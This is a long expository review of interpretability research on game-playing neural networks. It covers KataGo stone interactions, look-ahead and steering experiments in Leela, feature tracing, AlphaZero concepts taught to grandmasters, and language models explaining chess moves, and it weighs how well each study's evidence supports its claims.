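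His comparison of Stockfish 17.1 with Leela is more informative about the engines themselves. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish 17.1 and Leela both preferred White, but Stockfish 17.1 gave a white rook much more weight than Black's queen, while Leela weighted the two about equally. This is only one position, and he did not test whether such values help players learn.

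### Groups of stones in KataGo

Shapley values divide credit among individual pieces, but Go players think in shapes. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for groups of stones that act together in KataGo's value network, leaving out the policy and the search. The paper expresses the network's output as v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is White's probability of winning. In each position, the researchers choose five white and five black stones, keep all the others fixed, and run the network on all 1,024 boards produced by keeping or removing each of the ten.

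The interaction of a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, |S| is the number of stones in S, and v(T) is the output when only the stones in T remain of the ten. For two stones, this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). If each stone adds 0.3 alone and the two add 1.0 together, their interaction is 0.4. It disappears as soon as either stone does, so it is an AND effect.

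The team added OR effects, which last as long as at least one stone of the group remains. For the two guards above, AND effects alone would need three terms (0.6, 0.6 and −0.6), while a single OR effect of 0.6 is enough.

Adding up all the effects reproduces v on each of the 1,024 boards. This is true of any function, so it isn't evidence about KataGo. The empirical finding is that most of the effects are small, with 80 to 85 per cent negligible in the first version of the method.

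Many of the remaining effects involved large groups of stones, partly because removing stones at random can leave one side far ahead, whereas in real games the two sides have similar numbers. On such lopsided boards v levels off instead of growing with the lead, and the formula makes this flattening look like interactions among many stones. Zhou and colleagues subtracted a correction for each degree of imbalance. After the correction, more than 90 per cent of the effects across 50 positions were small, and those of large groups were much weaker.

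Part of this sparsity comes from the method, which splits v into AND and OR effects in a way that minimizes their total size. The corrected effects also describe an adjusted score instead of KataGo's own output. The "few" effects number about 100 to 250 per position, out of just over 2,000.

That is too many for a person to study, so the team concentrated on combinations of stones that recur in several groups. They selected 50 combinations with guidance from co-authors who were professional Go players. They then assigned each combination a share of every interaction that contained it, in proportion to its number of stones.

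The players recognised some of the results. In one game, a combination became worth less to White when a particular white stone joined it, and they agreed that this stone contributed little. Other results confused them. In another game, one set of three stones scored +1.00 for White and an overlapping set scored −1.15, and they could see no reason for either. They also considered one stone valuable although the scores gave it a low value. Such disagreements might reveal new knowledge about Go, or they might come from boards unlike any in KataGo's training. The study has no test to tell which, and it did not measure whether anyone's play improved.

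### Predicting the effect of a change

Altered boards give better evidence when the correct response is known in advance. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses such boards to test an image generator that marks its move on a picture of the board. The generator is far from superhuman and finds the best move in 56 per cent of chess puzzles.

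In one puzzle, the model correctly sacrifices a rook to force mate in three. Adding a white bishop on c3 lets the queen give mate immediately on h8, because the bishop guards that square, and the model switches to the queen move. Removing pieces one at a time from the new board shows that the model's confidence in this move depends most on the added bishop and on a black pawn that blocks the king's only escape. This fits the position, because the move is mate only when both pieces are there.

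Over thousands of such changes, the model did less well than this example suggests. When the best move stayed the same, the model kept its move 82 per cent of the time. When the best move changed, it found the new one 40 per cent of the time and kept its old move 35 per cent of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position found the new best move only 7 per cent of the time. The model is therefore doing more than recalling its training examples, but it often misses changes to the board that call for a different move.

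Removing a piece is an easy way to find out which pieces a program's output depends on, even if the program is superhuman. An explanation of why those pieces matter must also let researchers predict what the program will do on other boards, preferably legal ones that differ in only one relevant way. A correct prediction doesn't show where in the network the difference takes effect, so researchers also use pairs of boards for activation patching, in which they copy activations from a run on one board into a run on the other.

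## Changing the network's activations to find what causes a move

Activation patching uses two boards that differ in one detail, such as an extra pawn. The network prefers a certain move on the original board but not on the altered one. A researcher runs the network on both boards, then reruns it on the original, replacing the activations at one place with those from the altered run. If the move's probability drops sharply, the choice depended on information in the activations at that place. If the probability hardly changes, either the information wasn't there or other parts of the network carried it too.

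Unlike a probe, patching can show whether the network uses the information and where in the network a change to the board takes effect.

### A network with one token per square

The method suits Leela's newer networks because their activations belong to particular squares. These networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A language model keeps a list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and Leela's networks keep one for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square's list separately. Finally, the policy head scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

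In practice, each square's list seems to stay tied to that square, although attention could spread information across the board until the list for h4 had little to do with h4. Monroe and colleagues give an example from Chessformer, the design they use both for Leela and for Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. A Chessformer attention head adds two scores for each pair of squares. The first compares the activations on the two squares. The second comes from a compressed summary of the whole position and reflects how pieces move. For a white rook on c1, the first score picks out important pieces, the second picks out squares a rook's move away, and their sum picks out a pinned black knight on c5.

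The geometric score changes mainly with properties of the whole position, such as the stage of the game, and less with where individual pieces are. Monroe and colleagues also report features that respond to forks, pins and patterns that have no familiar name. An attention pattern, like a probe's score, doesn't show that the choice of move depends on it.

### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's policy network takes account of moves it would play later, even in a single pass without search. The network they studied has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, with 24 attention heads each.

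They needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance, and started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move. They applied three filters with the help of a much smaller network of only 390,000 parameters:

- The small network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, so the puzzle is hard.
- Leela's network gives each of those moves at least 50 per cent, so there is a correct line for it to represent.
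- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so the line is close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square that the solver's piece has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results therefore mostly concern one kind of tactic.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it might store information about the rook move in its activations for h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

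The team altered each puzzle's board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that lowered the winning move's probability in Leela's network to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network, so that patching would pick up what Leela's network computes but the small one doesn't. They also retrained Leela's network slightly so that it no longer relied on the game's earlier positions, which an altered board doesn't have.

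They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the winning move's log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the early layers, the altered square matters most, which is expected because nothing else differs between the two inputs. In the late layers, the winning move's landing square matters most, which is also expected because the policy head computes the move's score from it. In the layers between, the most important square is the one where the solver's next move will land (h4 in the example). Patching it at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect of any remaining square in each puzzle averages only 0.55.

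One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, has a larger average effect than any other. For every position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information flows between each pair of squares. In this head, Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the landing square of the solver's next move to the landing square of the winning move. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

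Another experiment tested whether the network considers what happens after the next move. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, the attention pattern resembles the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the solver's next move is a rook move, "rook heads" could carry information about what the rook will attack from its new square. The team blocked information flowing out of that square in the heads for the relevant piece, except to the piece's current square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the next move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

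A probe predicted the solver's next move from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when it used activations from an untrained copy of the network.

### What "look-ahead" means here

Jenner and colleagues use "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents a later move in the best line and that this representation affects its current choice of move. They don't claim that the network does this in every position, or that it compares several lines, which they would call search. They also can't say exactly how the network computes the later move.

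A network that had only learned many tactical patterns might also store something on h4, so the importance of that square is weak evidence by itself. The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain this way, since it suggests that the network works out what the rook would do on a square it hasn't reached. The evidence is incomplete, though, because patching the square where the opponent's reply lands has no comparable effect, even when that square differs from the solver's squares. The team suggests that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the winning move any worse.

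Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines in the same network. He counts the moves of both players, so his "seventh move" is the solver's fourth. A probe predicts a move's landing square less accurately the further ahead the move is. For the solver's fourth move, its accuracy is low but above that of a probe on an untrained network. Cruz thinks this move is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

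He also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found large differences in which heads matter. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to and the solver's next move lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. If the opponent's reply lands on a new square, no single head has a strong effect. The weight that Jenner and colleagues set to zero therefore belongs to a mechanism for certain exchanges and sacrifices rather than to a general planner.

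On 609 further puzzles with an alternative line, Cruz found that disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line at a time, but doesn't prove that it compares their values, as the tree search does.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues read a policy from each layer of the same network and found winning moves that it represents but doesn't choose. To read layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and sent the result through the ordinary policy head. The method needs no training, unlike others that train a small translator to reproduce the final output from an earlier layer. That training would hide the disagreements the team was looking for.

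The resulting policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament among them, the policy read from the input was rated 351. The rating rose to 993 at layer 5, but only to 1082 at layer 10. It then jumped to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

The top-ranked move doesn't improve steadily from layer to layer, however. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The first layers rank captures highest, and the sacrifice moves into first place at layer 6 with 27 per cent. A losing queen check overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move does so at layer 12. The sacrifice is first again at layer 13 with 49 per cent, and it has 88 per cent in the output.

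In other puzzles, the winning move doesn't return in the output. The team found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" that passed the same difficulty filters as those of Jenner and colleagues. The full network also had to find the rest of the solution after the first move was played. It solved 23,601 other puzzles that passed the filters. The team also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

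The lost moves have a lot in common. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning here that the solver's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. About three quarters of the winning moves are checks, and a similar share are captures. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

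### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a failure to compute the winning line could explain the forgotten puzzles. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found much the same pattern. The landing square of the solver's next move is again unusually important in the middle layers. In 61.6 per cent of the puzzles, zeroing the one weight in head 12 of layer 12 has a larger effect than zeroing all the others. A probe reads the next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

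By the team's criterion, look-ahead is present in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could patch. This does not show whether look-ahead put the winning move in the lead at layer 13, just before the final layer. The team examined 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the winning move leads at that layer. When they cut the single weight, the move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. When they also cut a corresponding weight in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent. When they instead cut the strongest other weight in each of the two heads, the move lost its lead in 7.5 per cent.

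The team treats these figures as lower bounds because the information can take other routes. Even so, the figures do not show that look-ahead produced the solution in most of the puzzles. In some puzzles, an earlier layer may have chosen the right move just because it was a check or a capture.

"Solved" here refers only to the policy. At the puzzle position, the value network estimates the solver's chance of winning at 21.6 per cent on average, and rates a loss as more likely. The estimate rises to 75.6 per cent after the winning move is played. So when the network fails to choose the winning move, it has not already evaluated the position as won.

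### The shift towards safe moves

Because the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safety. They measured this with four of Stockfish 8's concepts: the safety of the player's own king, the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king. A layer's preference for a concept is

Δc = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

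where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move improves the concept for the player. Suppose a sacrifice changes the player's king safety by −20 centipawns and a quiet king move changes it by +30. A layer that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a preference of 0. With 0.2 and 0.8, the preference is +20.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 onwards, this preference weakens, while the preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grows. In the output, all four reach similar values. The later layers therefore become more cautious than the earlier ones, but this isn't evidence that they value safety more than attack. (The absolute values of different concepts aren't comparable,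 so only the trends count.)

This trend might help make the network stronger. Most sacrifices that look attractive lose, and the middle layers' policies, which favor them more, play about a thousand Elo points worse than the full network.

### Steering against safety

To find out whether the caution actually causes the lost moves, the team built a steering vector for each concept and layer:

1. They calculated the full network's preference for the concept on 10,000 positions from computer games.
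2. For each activation at the chosen layer, they calculated the gradient, meaning how much the preference would rise if that activation rose slightly.
3. They averaged the gradients over all positions and all 64 squares, which gave a single list of 768 numbers.
4. They scaled this list to a length of 1 to obtain the vector v.

They then changed the activations h on every square of that layer to

h′ = h + α × L × v

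where L is the average length of the activations at that layer and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the network towards moves that improve the concept for the player, and a negative α pushes it away from them. The construction uses no puzzles.

With many concepts, layers and strengths to choose from, the best setting will look good partly by luck. The team therefore chose the best strength on a random half of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this with 200 different splits. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

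A strong push in any direction might change the network's choices, so the team tested 50 random vectors with the same procedure, again choosing the best strength for each. The safety vectors did substantially better. But random vectors are fairly easy to beat, because most have little to do with the choice of move, whereas a gradient is constructed to give a direction that changes it. The vectors for Stockfish's other concepts are a tougher comparison. Some of them also helped, but when the team selected from all the concepts separately for each split, the selected concept was related to safety every time.

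The vector might also just promote checks and captures, whether or not they are risky. Concepts that separate checks and captures from other moves tended to steer better, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety-related concepts, all except the safety of the player's own king, steered clearly better than this tendency predicts.

For the main test, the team fixed the setting that did best on the general puzzles (the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5) and applied it to the forgotten puzzles. They excluded 53 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles because those were also in the general set. The steered network solved 71.7 per cent of the remaining 8,595.

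### Does the choice of puzzles inflate the effect?

The 8,595 puzzles are a sample of the network's failures, so steering could only improve the result. Many were also near misses, with the network giving the winning move a median probability of 16 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues compared the random vectors on the general puzzles, so it is unclear how many of the forgotten puzzles a random push of the same size would have recovered. The general puzzles are a better measure of how steering affects the network's play in tactical positions. On these, the same steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that the network had solved before, a net gain of 3.9 percentage points.

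Choosing puzzles by the success of an earlier layer adds another bias. A puzzle counts as solved internally if any layer before the last finds the solution, so it has many chances to qualify. Early layers favour captures and some later ones favour checks, so some successes must be luck, and the selection favours puzzles whose solution is a capture or a check. The difficulty filters also favour sacrifices. In the general set, which has no such filters, sacrifices occur in 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 26 per cent of the solved ones. The difference between forgotten and solved puzzles is therefore real, but the 87.3 per cent rate of sacrifices in the main set is partly a result of the selection.

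Among the general puzzles, steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones, which an earlier layer had solved, and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. The forgotten puzzles were therefore more likely to be recovered, although this could simply be because the network was already closer to choosing the right move in them. The percentages also imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to restore. In those cases, steering made the network more willing to play an attacking move that happened to be right.

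Other evidence supports the idea of a late override. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so it loses first place only in the final feed-forward step. When the team steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer. The experiments make a good case that a late preference for caution makes the network miss many winning sacrifices. They are less convincing on whether the network had already calculated those sacrifices, because the team could show this directly for fewer than half of the puzzles it tested.

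In effect, the steered network plays more aggressively. The team tested it only on puzzles, where aggression works much more often than in ordinary positions, so it is unknown whether this style weakens its play in full games, or by how much.

### Following the computation through the network

The steering vector shows that a broad change to the activations alters the choice of move, but it doesn't show which steps of the computation that change affects. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace those steps in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network.

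Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a sparse replacement for every feed-forward and attention step, a second model that imitates the step using a few active features at a time. For the feed-forward step, it has the form

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where x is the input to the step, z is the list of features, and ŷ is the imitation of the step's output. TopK keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. The replacement for attention similarly splits the heads into many small units, each of which carries a single number between squares.

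Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation. On a scale of 1 to 5, the features averaged 4.15 for the feed-forward steps and 3.73 for attention, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The team also wrote rules for some features and checked them on the board. The rule for one feature was that an enemy rook defends the square along a rank. This was true in 99.3 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 23.8 per cent of the cases the rule covers, so it detects something narrower than the rule.

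To build a "reasoning pathway" for a move, the team suppresses one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the original network's activations, and records how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects. They then suppress each of these in turn and link it to the later features that change.

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7.

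Parts of the pathway make sense in chess terms. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend h7. Three features carry information from d3 to h7, and cutting this connection lowered the mate's probability from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. The feature for squares defended by a rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the mate's probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

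The oddest finding concerns White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing it from the board, or suppressing the feature that registers it, makes the network choose the mate with great confidence:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
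| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues explain this as the network giving too much weight to defence. They argue that without the pawn, the network treats the queen on h3 as unprotected and becomes more likely to move it. It also treats g7 as exposed to a rook attack and becomes less likely to move the pawn that guards it.

The table supports their claim that the pawn signal causes the hesitation, but fits the rest of the explanation less well. Taking on d7 also moves the queen, and its probability collapses along with the pawn move's. Direct tests of the intermediate steps also produced small effects. Pushing down a feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, and copying the rook-threat feature to g7 lowered the pawn move's probability by 3.2 points. Both effects are far smaller than the jump of about 60 points that needs explaining.

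In the queen-exchange test, the team also subtracted twice the feature's contribution. This reverses the feature's effect instead of removing it, so the result shows that the direction matters but doesn't show how much the network normally relies on it.

Across many positions, the team took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-scoring moves and divided the number of shared features by the number in either set. The average overlap was 7 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent when one move scored clearly higher than the other. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network represents several lines side by side. However, some of the separation follows from the network's design, because the policy head scores each move from its own pair of squares. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap was 13.7 per cent, about twice the average.

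A case study can show that a computation exists in the network, but not how common it is. The team studied one network and chose the example because it was instructive. They acknowledge that many features remain uninterpretable, that the replacements imitate the network imperfectly, and that some of their tactical labels are right only about 70 per cent of the time.

### From the network's preference to the engine's move

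These interventions all measure the policy network's preference, not the full engine's choice. For the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine with its default settings and different limits on the number of positions in the search tree. They compared the normal engine with a version that takes its policy from layer 13 but is otherwise unchanged. The table shows the share of the 8,648 puzzles in which each version plays the winning move.

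| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy read from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The engine finds more than half of the moves that the network loses when it searches eight positions, and nearly all of them when it searches 2,048. The final layer's caution thus mainly delays the search in finding the sacrifice. But the final layer helps on the puzzles that the full network solves. The policy from layer 13 finds only 76.7 per cent of those moves by itself, and 99.6 per cent with a search of 32 positions.

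In Lin and colleagues' mate-in-one example, the engine would probably need even less search to choose the mate. The policy gives the move a probability of 28.8 per cent, so the search would visit it almost immediately and score the checkmate as a certain win. The g2 pawn may explain why the policy doesn't give the mate a higher probability, but it would have almost no influence on the move the engine plays.

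Replacing the policy with the one from layer 13 is the only change to the network that researchers traced through the search in these studies. It replaces the entire final layer, so it can't show which features or squares affect the engine's decision. To explain a move by the full engine, researchers would have to apply the same intervention to both the policy and the value estimates at every position in the tree, then record how the visit counts at the root change.

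## Testing explanations on players and on unseen positions

Experiments on a network's activations can show what affects its choice of move, but not whether a player could learn anything from the finding. An explanation that fits one position may fail in another. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on strong players and on positions that were not used to produce the explanations.

Probes can only look for concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people may lack, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. (The journal PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.)

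### Finding a concept that has no name

Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so the team started from AlphaZero's search. The search tree for a position contains the line AlphaZero prefers and other lines with fewer visits or lower values. The team assumed that AlphaZero prefers its line because of some concept, such as more active pieces, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. The product of v with the activations should then be higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. To find such a direction, they solve this problem:

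minimise Σ |vᵢ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T − 5

Here T is the length of the preferred line, and z⁺(t) is the list of activations t steps into that line. The list z⁻(t, j) comes from a rejected line that the team picked at step j. Using rejected lines from several steps adds constraints, so fewer directions satisfy them all by chance. If a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

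The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours. Minimising the sum of absolute values makes the vector sparse, as it did for the AlphaZero probes. As written, though, the problem has a useless solution, v = 0, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. Ruling it out requires an extra condition, for example that the left side exceeds the right by at least 1.

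In an invented example with that margin, a layer has three activations. The preferred line differs from one rejected line by (0.5, 2, −1) and from another by (−1, 2, 0.5). The smallest vector that satisfies both constraints is (0, 0.5, 0), since 0.5 × 2 = 1 in both cases. It uses only the activation that is clearly higher in both comparisons. Layer 19, which the team mainly used, has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. Many vectors can therefore fit a handful of lines without meaning anything in other positions.

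The team first tried the method on concepts with known labels, using a simpler version that compares positions with and without the concept. On unseen positions at layer 19, the constraints held 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Adding the vector for a strategic theme to the activations also helped AlphaZero's policy solve more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the policy can use such vectors, although the themes tested were ones that people had already named.

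### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

To find difficult positions, the team compared the policies of two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart and kept positions where the two versions chose different moves. Most of the vectors from these positions failed one of two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector v, the team collected prototypes, positions in which the preferred line scores at least as high on v as the rejected line at every step. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, to copy the policy of the final version, the teacher, on some of the prototypes, and counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest. The student was the latest version whose top move agreed with the teacher's less than 20 per cent of the time. This requirement alone removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

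Any extra training might improve a student, so the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's test positions than those trained on the prototypes, so the students learned something more specific from the prototypes than general chess skill.

The other filter measured novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and on the same number from human games. They extracted the main directions in each set of activations, and used the first k directions from each set to reconstruct the concept vector. The novelty score is

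(error with k directions from human games) − (error with k directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors passed both filters.

"Novel" here means rare or absent in human games. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain some patterns that the human games lack, but players may know a pattern well and still rarely use it, because they consider it too risky or because the positions it needs seldom arise. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter doesn't compare AlphaZero's understanding with that of human players.

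### The grandmaster study

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One had a rating between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player chose a move in each puzzle without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred line.
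3. The player chose a move in new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores without naming the players. The number of puzzles per phase can be worked out from the study's design, and the numbers of correct answers can be worked out from the percentages.

| Player | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
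| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, going from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time if every answer were independent and the puzzles equally hard, but answers from the same player on the same concept are related, and the team acknowledges that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality. Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers, and Player 4 for one.

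The bigger problem is that no comparable players went through the first and third phases without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Practice or a somewhat easier set of puzzles in the third phase would have produced the same result. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster may do better by guessing that the expected move is a quiet one that gains space, without having learned any particular concept. The test on networks controlled for this by training some students on random positions. The equivalent would have been to have some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games.

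The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the third phase, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. The positions were ones where two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the grandmaster's move may sometimes have been nearly as good as AlphaZero's.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players had to learn, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5, waits for Black to chase it away with the pawn move h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight in one of the main lines, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn is still on h7. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". At first they found none of AlphaZero's moves in this concept's four puzzles, and later they found two in four new ones.

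Another player had the opposite experience with a concept about giving up material for space. They found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle, but rejected its move in a third-phase puzzle because the opponent could keep an extra pawn.

The discovered concepts come without names or definitions, so players receive a set of examples as the explanation. The team later linked the vectors to known concepts and found that the concept in the bishop example is strongly related to space and to recapturing pieces. This helps describe the concept but also raises the question of how much of it is new. The study makes it plausible that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but it can't separate the contribution of the concept vectors from that of studying AlphaZero's analysis.

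### Properties that must hold on other boards

Press and Golubev test explanations without needing a player to learn anything. In their study, an explanation is a true-or-false property of a board, written as a short computer program. It has to distinguish positions after Stockfish's best move from positions after a weaker one.

They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and the alternative is at least 75 centipawns worse. Stockfish then played several plausible continuations after each move. The resulting boards form three groups:

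- Positives follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives follow the best move, but the player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

All the boards are quiet, with no check or obvious capture pending. A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes a property that should be true of the positives and false of the negatives. The test uses eight new boards from each group, and the model never sees any nearby negatives in advance. The generalization score is

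score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

In one position, the best move is to capture on d4 with a pawn, and the alternative is to capture on b5 with the queen. The property "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two sets of continuations, although the pawn hardly explains why one side stands better. It's an accident of how the two lines developed. The nearby negatives reveal this because they share their early moves with a positive continuation. If the eight test boards in each group all behave like the published example, the results are:

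| Group | Correct answer | "Black has a pawn on d6" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | False would be wrong; True is right | True | 100% |
| Negatives | False | False | 100% |
| Nearby negatives | False | True | 0% |

The score is therefore 0, whereas the average of the three accuracies would have been 67 per cent. Taking the minimum also gives a score of 0 to any property that is always true or always false.

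Direct prompting produced many properties of this kind. Two examples came from Anthropic's models. For one position, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. For another, Opus 5 proposed only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both properties fit the boards the models had seen but were also true of every nearby negative.

### Searching for reusable properties

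To get better explanations from the same language models, Press and Golubev introduced BinProp, a method that builds a list of general properties before it explains any move. It uses 100,000 positions that are clearly good for the player to move and 100,000 that are clearly bad. In each of 100 rounds, the language model proposes a property f, and the program calculates

Δ(f) = (share of winning positions where f is true) − (share of losing positions where f is true)

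"The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so its Δ is 0.56. A property needs a Δ above 0.01 to stay on the list. To avoid duplicates, the program also rejects a new property if an existing one holds in more than 70 per cent of the winning positions where the new one holds. If the new property has a higher Δ than the properties it overlaps, it replaces them instead. After each rejection, the model gets feedback and often examples of boards where the property failed.

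To explain a move, BinProp checks each property in the list against the four positives and four negatives. A property's fit is the lower of its accuracy on the positives and its accuracy on the negatives. BinProp ranks the properties by Δ × fit and selects the top three, which another step turns into prose.

BinProp raised the average score of all eight language models:

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
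|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of all eight | 7.9% | 23.5% |

For DeepSeek, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. For the other seven models it doesn't.

A program that answered true or false by coin toss on each board would average about 35 per cent, more than any model achieved in chess. Real properties can score lower than that because the boards in a group are so similar. If a pawn is on d6 in one nearby negative, it is probably on d6 in most of the others, so an irrelevant property tends to get the whole group wrong. The scores are useful for comparing methods on the same boards, but they are not shares of correct explanations, and an average of 29.6 per cent doesn't show that the explanations are good.

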